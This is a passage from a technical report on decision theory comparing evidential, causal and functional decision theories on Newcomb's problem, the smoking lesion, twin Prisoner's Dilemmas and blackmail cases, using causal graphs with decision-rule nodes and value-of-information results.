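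Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only by changing her beliefs and desires, which she knows, so the act gives her no further evidence of the cause. This defence fails if the cause acts by another route or if she doesn't know her own inclinations well enough. Ahmed describes such a route for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Alice may think that she and her partner share a mechanism of deliberation that is partly random. She can't predict its outcome from her desires or from how she is leaning halfway through. She learns the outcome by deciding, and then has evidence about her partner.

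Neal constructs a smoking lesion that affects which decision rule people use, so those who have it tend to reason like causalists and smoke. Everybody in his story wants to smoke and knows that the correlation with cancer isn't causal. Eells would object that rational people all use the correct rule, and Neal replies that decades of debate show careful people making lasting mistakes about which rule that is. Ahmed thinks such a lesion is absurd, because a lesion that promotes smoking would do so even among people who have never heard of the correlation, for whom EDT and CDT agree. This is a good objection to any realistic lesion, but Neal points out that one can stipulate that everybody has heard of the correlation.

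For the two theories to conflict in Neal's story, the agent must also learn which rule it follows only by acting on it. If it could tell in advance that it reasons by EDT, that fact would itself be a tickle. It would indicate that the agent probably lacks the lesion, so smoking would be no further evidence, and EDT would recommend smoking.

How completely an agent must know itself depends on the stakes. In the invented example, EDT favours abstaining only if the chance of cancer is more than 10 percentage points higher given smoking than given abstaining, once the agent has accounted for everything it has noticed. Before that, the gap is 30 points, so a rough sense of its own craving may be enough to close most of it. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours one box as long as the chance of a full box is more than 0.1 points higher given that choice, so self-knowledge that is enough to make EDT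 favour smoking might not change its recommendation here.

Sjölander's formal model of the smoking lesion, in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), shows the same weak point. Each variable is a function of its parents and independent noise, much as in a SCIM, and each agent has two additional variables, one for the decision theory it follows and one for its beliefs. These two variables determine the act of an EDT or CDT agent, so the lesion can affect the act only through them. In the main version of the model the lesion affects neither, so it could not change anyone's act in a population of only EDT and CDT agents. The correlation between smoking and cancer must therefore come from people who follow some other theory or none.

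An EDT agent that understood this would have reason to doubt that statistics about those people apply to it. But Sjölander notes that one can add arrows from the lesion to the theory or the beliefs. With an arrow from the lesion to the theory, his model matches Neal's story, and a mixed population of EDT and CDT agents can show the correlation.

### A predictor that could exist

Neal disagrees with Ahmed that Newcomb's problem is science fiction, and describes a predictor that needs only statistics. It sorts people into categories by characteristics such as schooling or brain volume and finds out how often people in each category take one box. To learn this, it has to run trials with real money in which it lies to people about its accuracy, and repeat them until the accuracy it claims is one it can achieve.

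One of his examples divides people into two categories. The first contains 80% of people, 5% of whom take one box, and the second contains the other 20%, 55% of whom take one box. If the predictor always guesses the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalise these rates at about 77% by predicting one box for everyone in the second category and a random 14% of the first. This is far above EDT's threshold of 50.05%.

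The player must also believe that the accuracy applies to her. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she is in the position of the philosophy student on the game show. If she has no idea which category she is in, she should use the overall rate. Neal calculates what she should believe if she knows her category but not how the predictor treats it. In his example, the overall accuracy is 70%, the two categories hold 80% and 20% of people, and she has no prior opinion about how either behaves. She should then put the predictor's accuracy at about 72% if she is in the larger category and about 63% if she is in the smaller one.

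With more lopsided prior beliefs, the results move further from 70%. In Neal's most extreme example, a member of the smaller category should think the predictor 77% likely to be right if she takes one box and only 29% if she takes two. Neal does not count this as Newcomb's problem, because he requires the predictor to be equally accurate for both choices. EDT and CDT still disagree about it. The opaque box is full with a probability of about 77% given that she takes one box and 71% given that she takes two, and that six-point gap is far more than EDT needs to recommend taking one.

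In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran an experiment that closely resembled Newcomb's problem. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They also claimed that 92% of those who took one box had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, and only about a dollar was at stake, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, although they chose the rule using the same 40 people, which inflates that figure.

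### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem taunt those who take both by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Most two-boxers leave with only $1,000, and a player about to take both boxes has no reason to expect to be an exception, so taking both seems to amount to choosing the smaller payoff.

The causalist replies that one-boxers and two-boxers did not have the same opportunities. The opaque box was full for most one-boxers and empty for most two-boxers, and no player's choice affected its contents. Nozick imagined a friend who could see into the box and who, whatever she saw, would want the player to take both boxes.

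Neal strengthens the reply with an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor fills everybody's opaque box if most people in the city would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Players know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A player who considers herself typical takes her own choice as evidence about the majority, so under EDT the expected value of taking one box is $800,000 and that of taking two is $201,000. Yet the taunt does not apply, because in either kind of city each two-boxer ends up $1,000 richer than each one-boxer.

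One-boxers can do better on average when players from many cities are pooled. Suppose the cities are the same size, and half have 80% one-boxers while the other half have 20%. Across all the cities, the average one-boxer gets $800,000 and the average two-boxer gets $201,000, although two-boxers do better within every city. Neal makes the same concession about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators can do better on average if the players come from several groups and each meets someone from their own group. He still thinks defecting is right, because nobody can choose which group to belong to. A defender of EDT can answer that nobody knows which group she belongs to either, and that her choice is the best evidence she has. Comparing winnings can't settle this, because the two sides agree on the figures but disagree about which average should guide a choice.

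Sjölander proposes instead to judge decision theories by the average utility each would produce if a policy-maker spread it through a whole population, for instance by education. This measure also uses an intervention, but on the theory rather than the act. In the smoking example, a population of CDT agents would all smoke and average −25. A population of EDT agents would all abstain and average −35, because abstaining does not remove anyone's lesion.

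In Newcomb's problem, whether CDT or EDT does better depends on what the predictor looks at. Getting people to use CDT instead of EDT gains each of them the $1,000 in the clear box, but may make the predictor more likely to expect them to take both boxes. Sjölander shows that CDT does better if that probability rises by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.1 percentage points at the usual stakes. CDT would therefore do better if the predictor used only age and education, because its predictions wouldn't change. A predictor that reads body language or brain activity might detect the new way of thinking, in which case EDT would do much better. We can't tell which kind of predictor we face from a long record of correct predictions, because both kinds can be accurate as long as nobody interferes with how people think.

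He also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act that it expects would give it, individually, the most utility. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off abstaining, with a utility of 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. Sjölander's CDT agents look at the population average, so all of them smoke and the average utility is 0.6. Agents that follow personal decision theory each choose their own better option, so the average is 1. He proves that no theory can do better on his measure if the agents' beliefs are correct and the decision theory affects utility only through the act. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. There, agents that follow personal decision theory take both boxes and do no better than CDT agents.

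The proof is sound, but the comparison is unfair to both older theories. Sjölander suspects that some authors may already have had the individual's own utility in mind, but says he found no clear statement of this. In Neal's formulas, the agent conditions on everything it knows about itself under both CDT and EDT. A CDT agent that knows whether smoking suits it will therefore choose accordingly. Personal decision theory looks like CDT with better information, and its advantage comes from assuming that this information is perfect.

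The proof also handicaps EDT by assuming that EDT agents hold beliefs that were true of the population before the policy. Once everybody abstains, abstaining is no longer evidence of lacking the lesion, but the agents still act as if it were. An EDT agent that knew about the policy would not have this reason to abstain.

### When the predictor simulates the chooser

Neal thinks that sorting people into categories can produce decent predictions but never near-perfect ones. Some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a certain memory or whether a pencil breaks, so a predictor who was right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate each player's thoughts in detail. If a simulation that detailed is conscious, as Neal assumes, the player can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

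This changes what CDT recommends. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. There is then a forward path from the decision to the money, and an intervention keeps it. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that the simulation wants the real person to do well. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real, for an expected gain of

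½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent takes one box. This choice does not depend on the predictor's accuracy or on any belief that the two versions of the player choose alike.

The argument also does not depend much on assigning a probability of one half to being the simulation. By the same arithmetic, taking one box is better whenever that probability is above 1 in 1,001. But the simulation must care somewhat about the real person. If it cared only about itself, it would have nothing at stake, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre, but an engineer could build software whose goals refer only to the copy that is running.

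He admits that the case may not count as Newcomb's problem, since the player is no longer sure that the prediction came before her choice. He also sets aside artificial players. A predictor could easily copy a program and run it in the same artificial surroundings, but he leaves open whether the right choice for a program would also be right for a person.

The link he draws between high accuracy and simulation can also fail for programs. If a program always takes both boxes, a predictor can read its code and predict its choice perfectly without running it. A more complicated program may also have some feature that reveals its choice. If the predictor relies on such a feature, there is no simulated copy that the program might turn out to be, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

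## Causal graphs with a node for the agent's decision rule

A predictor that reads a program's code learns how the program decides before the program makes a decision. A CID cannot represent this, because an arrow into a decision can only mean that the agent observes something, and the agent's policy can affect the world only through its action. Several researchers have therefore drawn graphs with a separate node for the agent's decision rule, which affects other variables besides the action.

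### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem, though he had defended taking both since the 1970s. He separates the agent's action from its "decision situation", the state of mind in which the agent decides, including its beliefs, its desires and the intention it forms. An ordinary decision graph has a node for the action, and a reflexive decision graph adds a node for the decision situation, with an arrow from it to the action.

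His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for forming, by midnight, the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she actually drinks. By noon the scan is over and she has no reason to drink, so if she foresees this, it seems she can't honestly form the intention. Spohn replies that it depends on when she decides. If she decides at noon, her decision comes too late to affect the scan, and she leaves the glass alone. If she decides before midnight and refuses to reconsider, the graph is

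Drinking ← Decision situation → Scan → Reward, together with Drinking → How she feels

Her decision now causes both the drinking and the reward. The money outweighs the misery, so she decides to drink, and at noon she does.

Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same shape:

Action ← Decision situation → Prediction → Payoff, together with Action → Payoff

Every arrow here is causal, and deciding to take one box makes it likely that the opaque box is full. The arrows match those in the common-cause CID of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent takes both boxes. The verdicts differ because the CID treats the common cause as something the agent observes, while Spohn treats it as what the agent is deciding. He accepts that the agent knows its own state of mind but removes that knowledge from the model before comparing the options.

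Spohn does this by deleting the decision situation and drawing an arrow from the action to each of the decision situation's other effects, even if that arrow runs backwards in time. He then cuts any arrows into the action. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves an arrow from the action to the prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow" and which a CID would not allow. It represents the fact that the action and the prediction had a common cause in the agent's decision.

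Spohn's theory differs from EDT because it counts an action's value as evidence only when that value comes from the effects of the decision. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn advises smoking, as CDT does. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the prediction may come before the player has heard of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational player was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. His graph does not fit a player who was truly undecided when the predictor examined her, though it fits better when the player is a program whose code already determines its answer.

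### Mechanism variables

Spohn adds a parent node to each action. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add one to every variable and call it a mechanism variable. Its value is the probability distribution of the original variable given that variable's other parents. This value is a set of parameters for a chance or utility variable and the decision rule for a decision.

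Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

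and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change before settling on a rule goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that has already settled on its rule keeps going right and succeeds 30% of the time. An ordinary graph of choice, position and reward can't distinguish these two experiments. A mechanised graph can, because it has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. Changing that mechanism also changes the rule, whereas moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has learned, does not.

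Kenton and colleagues use such arrows to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They point out that the arrows violate a common assumption in causal modelling, that mechanisms do not depend on one another. CIDs rely on the same assumption, so a change of policy in a CID cannot affect a prediction made before the decision.

Frameworks differ in which mechanisms may respond to which others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use the example of a worker who chooses whether to go to university and a firm that sees only the worker's education when it decides whether to hire. Each one's best decision rule depends on the other's, so the arrows between the two rules form a cycle. In their framework the parameters of chance variables, unlike decision rules, do not respond to other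 mechanisms.

A predictor could enter such a game as a second player who earns a point for guessing correctly. The following analysis is this report's own. Suppose each player chooses the best response to the other's rule. Taking both boxes is the agent's best response to any rule the predictor might follow, and predicting two boxes is the predictor's best response to that. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Although the predictor's rule responds to the agent's, the agent treats the predictor's rule as fixed when it chooses. A node for the decision rule does not lead to one-boxing unless the agent also considers what its rule affects.

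### Newcomb's problem with a decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction:

Decision ← Decision rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction → Payoff, together with Decision → Payoff

The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so a rule just names an action. Whether the rule is to take one box or both, the prediction matches it with a probability of 99%. The prediction depends on the rule and not on the decision. The rule replaces the vaguer "predisposition" in the simpler graph. The arrow from the rule to the decision does not mean that the agent observes its rule.

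Write D for the decision, Π for the decision rule and obs for whatever the agent has observed. EDT and CDT rank actions as before:

EDT: E[U | D=d, obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D=d), obs]

The third theory they consider is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduced it as the principle of treating one's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asking which output of that function would have the best results. They claim that its followers earn more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion problem. MacDermott and colleagues define it as

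FDT: E[U | do(Π=π)]

This simplifies the original a little. Yudkowsky and Soares choose the output for the current observation, while the formula chooses a whole rule.

EDT and CDT each give the same answer in this graph as in the simpler one. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction, and both changes affect the payoff along forward arrows. FDT therefore assigns $990,000 to one box and $11,000 to two boxes, the same values as EDT, without using a back-door path.

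A causalist can accept every arrow in this graph and still take both boxes. She agrees that setting the agent's rule before the predictor looked would have affected the money. But the agent is choosing now, and it can't change the rule it had then. Spohn faced the same difficulty when he had to suppose that the player had been committed all along. In terms of the graph, the disagreement is precisely about which node an agent should treat itself as setting.

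### When the agent sees the prediction

The version with two transparent boxes shows why it matters that a rule covers several possible observations. A careless statement of this version can be inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box, and the agent sees the contents before choosing. An agent could then follow the rule "take one box if and only if the second box is empty". This agent takes both boxes whenever the predictor expected it to take one, and takes one whenever the predictor expected it to take both, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about it.

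In the graph, the problem shows up as a cycle. The agent's observation requires an arrow from the prediction to the decision, and a prediction that tracks the decision requires one back:

Prediction → Decision → Prediction

MacDermott and colleagues stress that the problem does not come from backwards causation. This agent never takes one box when the second box is full, which already contradicts the claim that the second box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box.

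Some philosophers remove the problem by banning such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead follow an earlier approach in which the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if it expects the agent to take only that one. This is a fact about the decision rule, so the arrows no longer form a cycle:

Decision rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction → Decision, together with Decision rule → Decision

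The contrary agent no longer causes a problem. Its rule is to take both boxes if it sees that the second is full, so the predictor usually leaves that box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, but the prediction is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do if the box were full.

There are four decision rules without randomisation. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, their expected payoffs are as follows.

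| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

An agent that follows EDT or CDT takes what it sees as given. If the box is full, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, it takes both for the $1,000. It therefore follows the rule in the last row, which is worth $11,000 in expectation. Either agent would have chosen the rule worth $990,010 if it could have bound itself beforehand. The opaque version is worth $990,000 to an EDT agent, so seeing the contents costs it $979,000 in expectation, as the next section discusses.

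FDT picks that rule without any binding, because its formula does not condition on the observation. This property, called updatelessness, explains why FDT takes one box here without relying on its unusual notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless agent must both evaluate rules instead of actions and stop conditioning on what it sees. Evaluating rules is not enough by itself. If an agent has already taken into account that the box is full, it values any rule that takes both boxes on seeing a full one at $1,001,000, and any rule that takes only the full one at $1,000,000.

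Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, defend updateless choice by arguing that an agent choosing among rules can always pick the rule an observation-based agent would follow, but an observation-based agent can't always do the reverse. Updateless agents therefore do at least as well on average, judged before any observation. This argument will not persuade an agent that already sees the million and another $1,000 beside it. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that such an agent should act as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the box or is only part of the predictor's reasoning about what it would do. Neal's argument about simulations is similar, but it requires a conscious simulation, whereas an updateless agent behaves this way even if there is no simulation.

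### The twin and logical causation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, the agent knows that its opponent runs identical source code. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent that assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. Its twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

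EDT can also cooperate with a twin that is not an exact copy. If the opponent matches the agent's choice with probability m, whether the agent cooperates or defects, EDT values cooperation at 2m and defection at m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so it cooperates when m is above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system in such a dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, EDT values cooperation at 1.8 and defection at 1.2.

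Choosing a rule instead of an action does not change the CDT agent's answer, because neither player observes anything first. What matters is how to draw the connection between the two policies. MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways of understanding an intervention on the agent's policy. One is to change the physical result of compiling the source code on the agent's own machine. The twin's copy then stays as it was, and the common source code explains why the policies normally match:

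Agent's policy ← Source code → Twin's policy

The other is to suppose that this source code compiles differently everywhere. The twin's policy then changes too:

Agent's policy → Twin's policy

MacDermott and colleagues call a graph of the second kind logical-causal because its arrow represents the fact that identical programs have identical outputs, not a signal passing from one machine to the other. An updateless CDT agent uses the physical graph and defects, while an FDT agent uses the logical one and cooperates.

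Soares and Fallenstein show that the physical view makes a CDT agent's preferences depend on when it chooses. Before the agent is copied, rewriting itself to cooperate with its copy would raise its payoff from 1 to 2, because both versions would inherit the change. Once the copy exists, the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself, because doing so would not change the copy. In the physical graph, the agent can alter the common source of both versions before the copying, but only its own branch afterward.

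The Retro Blackmail case extends the point to predictors. A researcher who has read an AI trader's original source code can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the trader $150 million each. The trader can stop the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. Updateless CDT pays, because the researcher's forecast is based on an old copy of the code, and the trader's present policy has no physical effect on that copy. A trader that treats the old copy and itself as two instances of one function refuses to pay, so the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

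MacDermott and colleagues report that updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because their physical and logical graphs of the problem agree. This holds if the predictor examined the very policy that the agent is now using. If the predictor examined an earlier copy, a physical graph would need a common cause, as in the twin case, and updateless CDT would take both boxes.

### Six theories and their verdicts

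MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six decision theories by two properties. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical causal graph, or intervenes in a logical-causal graph. The second is whether the agent is updateful, meaning it chooses an action given its observations, or updateless. The transparent column shows what the agent does when it sees a full box.

| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent version | Twin |
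|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the action and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes physically on the action, given observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes logically on the action, given observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes physically on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
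| FDT | Intervenes logically on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |

As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, nobody had described updateful FDT before, though they see a resemblance to Spohn's theory. They suggest drawing its graph by reversing the arrow between the rule and the decision, so that choosing an action logically determines which rule the agent has. Spohn's shadow arrow also lets the action represent whatever produced it, although he interprets all the underlying arrows physically.

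The taxonomy simplifies an informal one by Scott Garrabrant, which separately distinguished agents that think of themselves as physical objects from agents that think of themselves as algorithms. With that distinction, there would be eight positions. MacDermott and colleagues merge two pairs because the distinction seems to make no difference to an agent that conditions. Evidence about what it will do here and now is also evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations.

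EDT and updateful FDT agree in every column of the table, and so do updateless EDT and FDT. An agent's choices in these three problems therefore cannot show whether it conditions or intervenes logically. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem alone also cannot show whether an agent is updateless.

### Where the dependencies would come from

An agent, or anyone predicting it, also has to find out which numbers belong in the graph. Observation is enough for EDT, but CDT requires a randomised experiment. For updateless CDT, the experiment would have to assign decision rules instead of actions. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to find these numbers for FDT. An experimenter can change the program on one machine, but cannot make the same source code compile differently everywhere.

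Soares and Fallenstein had already described several obstacles. An agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a program written in another language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to work out how its choice bears on programs that are not copies, such as an opponent that mirrors it 80% of the time or one that relies on a rough model of its behaviour.

Soares and Fallenstein also examine a method that uses no graph. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a mathematical proof that some policy of its own would lead to that outcome. This finds copies automatically, since any proof has to take them into account. But the method can go wrong when applied to a program that always picks the lowest of three prizes. One can prove that the program does not pick the middle prize, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything, so one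 can also prove that if the program picks the middle prize, it receives the highest. The method may then recommend the middle prize. They conclude that there is not yet a satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give.

MacDermott and colleagues propose updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT, including for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. It needs only statistics about agents, their rules and their payoffs, but these are harder to collect than statistics about actions. In the transparent problem, a single trial shows what an agent does with a full box or with an empty one, but not both, so an observer would have to run the agent repeatedly or inspect its code to learn its rule.

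Updateless EDT has an advantage over ordinary EDT in Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem. An AI trader believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened and predicts the trader perfectly sends it a message in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the trader would pay on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for $100 million. On receiving it, an EDT trader reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it would lose $100 million instead of $150 million. It pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal.

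Soares and Fallenstein do not calculate what updateless EDT would do, but the figures settle it. A trader whose rule is to pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it expects to lose

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

A trader whose rule is to refuse loses money only if the scandal occurs, and the expected loss is $0.6 million. Before the message arrives, the rule is not evidence about the scandal, so a trader who follows updateless EDT refuses.

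Replacing FDT with updateless EDT is less secure in the smoking lesion problem, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an exception while noting that philosophers question whether it is well defined. With the invented figures from the previous section, updateless EDT's choice depends on whether the lesion influences the agent's decision rule. Suppose first that the lesion affects smoking only through a craving that the agent notices, and is unconnected to the rule. The chance of cancer is then 35% under every rule. Always smoking is worth −25, smoking only when the craving is present −30, and never smoking −35, so updateless EDT smokes. Now suppose, as in Neal's story, that the lesion affects which rule people follow, so that 80% of those with the lesion have the rule of smoking and 20% of the others do. Having that rule is then evidence of the lesion. Updateless EDT values smoking at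 −40 and abstaining at −20, so it abstains. FDT still smokes, because intervening on the rule does not change whether the agent has the lesion. Updateless EDT can therefore replace FDT only where nothing that matters to the agent also influences which rule it has.

### Decisions that have probabilities

MacDermott and colleagues warn that their models are not influence diagrams, although the models use the same square and diamond symbols. In an influence diagram, the decision has no distribution until the agent supplies a policy. In a mechanised causal Bayesian network, the decision rule has a distribution, and the decision has one that depends on the rule. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, arranges models in a grid by the kinds of causal question they answer and by whether they have no agents, one agent or many. He notes that every model in the grid can be given mechanism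 variables. CIDs are in the one-agent column, while the networks of MacDermott and colleagues are mechanised versions of a model in the no-agent column. Proofs about CIDs that rely on the agent being free to choose any policy therefore don't automatically apply to these networks. MacDermott and colleagues hope their graphs can be used to analyse the incentives of agents with different decision theories, but their paper does not do this.

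An agent can condition on an action only if the action has nonzero probability, but giving a tiny probability to an action it would otherwise never take can produce misleading evidence. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the action looks bad for a reason unrelated to its merits. Intervening on the action avoids this because it removes the connection between the action and the damage.

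EDT can also be formalised without causal arrows. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Their diagrams contain random processes and constraints, which discard every outcome that fails a condition. For Newcomb's problem, they model the agent and the predictor separately, then impose the constraint that the prediction equals the action. If each begins as a fair coin toss, the four combinations of action and prediction each have a probability of 25%. The constraint discards the two in which they differ, and the remaining total of 50% is rescaled to 100%. Adding the constraint that the agent takes one box leaves only the case with the full prize, while adding the constraint that it takes both leaves only the case with the small prize, so EDT recommends one box.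 The equality constraint has no direction, so it does not imply that the action causes the prediction or the reverse, and it does not determine what would happen to the prediction if someone set the action from outside.

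## The value of information when actions count as evidence

An EDT agent loses $979,000 on average if it sees into the opaque box before it chooses, and a CID cannot represent this loss. In a CID with one decision, an extra observation never lowers the expected utility an agent can attain, and a test on the graph identifies the observations that could raise it. The test can give the wrong answer when the agent's decision rule affects its payoff other than through its action.

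### Useful observations

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues measure an observation by what the agent would lose without it. An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the expected utility of the best policy. A variable that the agent does not observe has value of information if it would be material once someone added the link. It cannot be downstream of the decision, because the new link would then complete a cycle. Write V* for the expected utility of an optimal policy:

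Value of information of X = V*(with X → D) − V*(without X → D)

Their example is a program that predicts applicants' university grades from their high school and gender. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the quality of her education, but gender has no effect on grades:

Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy ← Predicted grade

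The predicted grade also has information links from high school and gender. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the students come from each of two schools, and that 80% of students from the first school and 30% from the second get high grades. A program given each student's school predicts high grades for the first group and low grades for the second, and is right 75% of the time. Without that information, it predicts a high grade for everyone and is right 55% of the time. The value of observing the school is therefore 0.20 if each correct prediction counts as 1, and the value of observing gender is zero.

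The graph gives the verdict on gender without any figures. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. Otherwise it is requisite. High school is requisite, because the path through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender has two paths to accuracy. One runs straight through the predicted grade, and conditioning on the predicted grade blocks it. The other is

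Gender → Predicted grade ← High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy

Here the predicted grade is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path at that point. But the program has observed the high school, which blocks the path one step later.

A graph admits value of information for X if observing X has positive value in at least one model with that graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when X is requisite after the link is in place. Earlier researchers had shown that nonrequisite variables never have value. The converse, called completeness, is harder to prove because a variable can be evidence about utility without changing the best action.

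The proof therefore constructs a model for each graph, as Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) describe in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. In the simplest case, the open path carries the result of a fair coin toss to the observation, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches the toss and 0 otherwise. The agent can always earn 1 with the observation but can expect at most 0.5 without it. If the path contains colliders, each one records whether its two neighbours on the path differ, so the agent can work out the toss by combining everything it observes.

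### Responding to a variable

Designers also want to know which variables would change an agent's decision, including variables that the agent never observes. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one setting of the noise variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues test whether a graph admits a response incentive on X by deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations and then checking for a directed path from X to the decision.

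In the grade example, such a path runs from race through high school to the predicted grade. No such path starts at gender, because its link has been removed. A response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's attribute would sometimes change the prediction. So the program has an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, even though data on an applicant's race would not improve its predictions when it already has data on her school. If the program loses access to the school, the response incentive on race disappears, but data on race could then improve the predictions. Response incentives can also be desirable, for example on a shutdown button.

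Everitt and colleagues note that their results on value of information do not require the arrows to be causal. Both V* and d-separation concern probabilities under each policy, which a diagram with some arrows reversed may represent equally well. Response incentives, like value of control, concern interventions, so they require causal arrows. If someone redraws the grade example with an arrow from high school to race, the new graph fits the same probabilities and gives the same results for value of information. But race no longer has a directed path to the prediction, so the graph no longer shows a response incentive. An appendix to the paper makes this point with an abstract example.

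Because of this exemption, part of the theory applies directly to an EDT agent. A modeller can draw Newcomb's problem with a non-causal arrow from the decision to the prediction, and the theorem on value of information then holds for every variable that is not downstream of the decision. The theorem can't be used to find the value of observing the prediction, because the prediction is downstream of the decision in that diagram.

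### Why free information cannot hurt in a CID

Adding an information link to a CID only adds policies, because the agent can still follow any of its old policies by ignoring the new observation. The maximum expected utility therefore cannot fall, so the value of information is never negative.

In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) defend a general principle of this kind, which they call Conditionality. It recommends making one's action depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. Taking the same action whatever the answer counts here as a way of depending on it. The agent need not learn the answer; it could, for example, program a computer to bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect.

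Looking first and then choosing is a different procedure. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it never does worse in expectation than choosing at once, if looking is free. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version of the theorem in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. For possible findings e, the two procedures have these values:

Choose at once: the maximum over d of Σₑ P(e) × E[U | do(D=d), e]

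Look first: Σₑ P(e) × the maximum over d of E[U | do(D=d), e]

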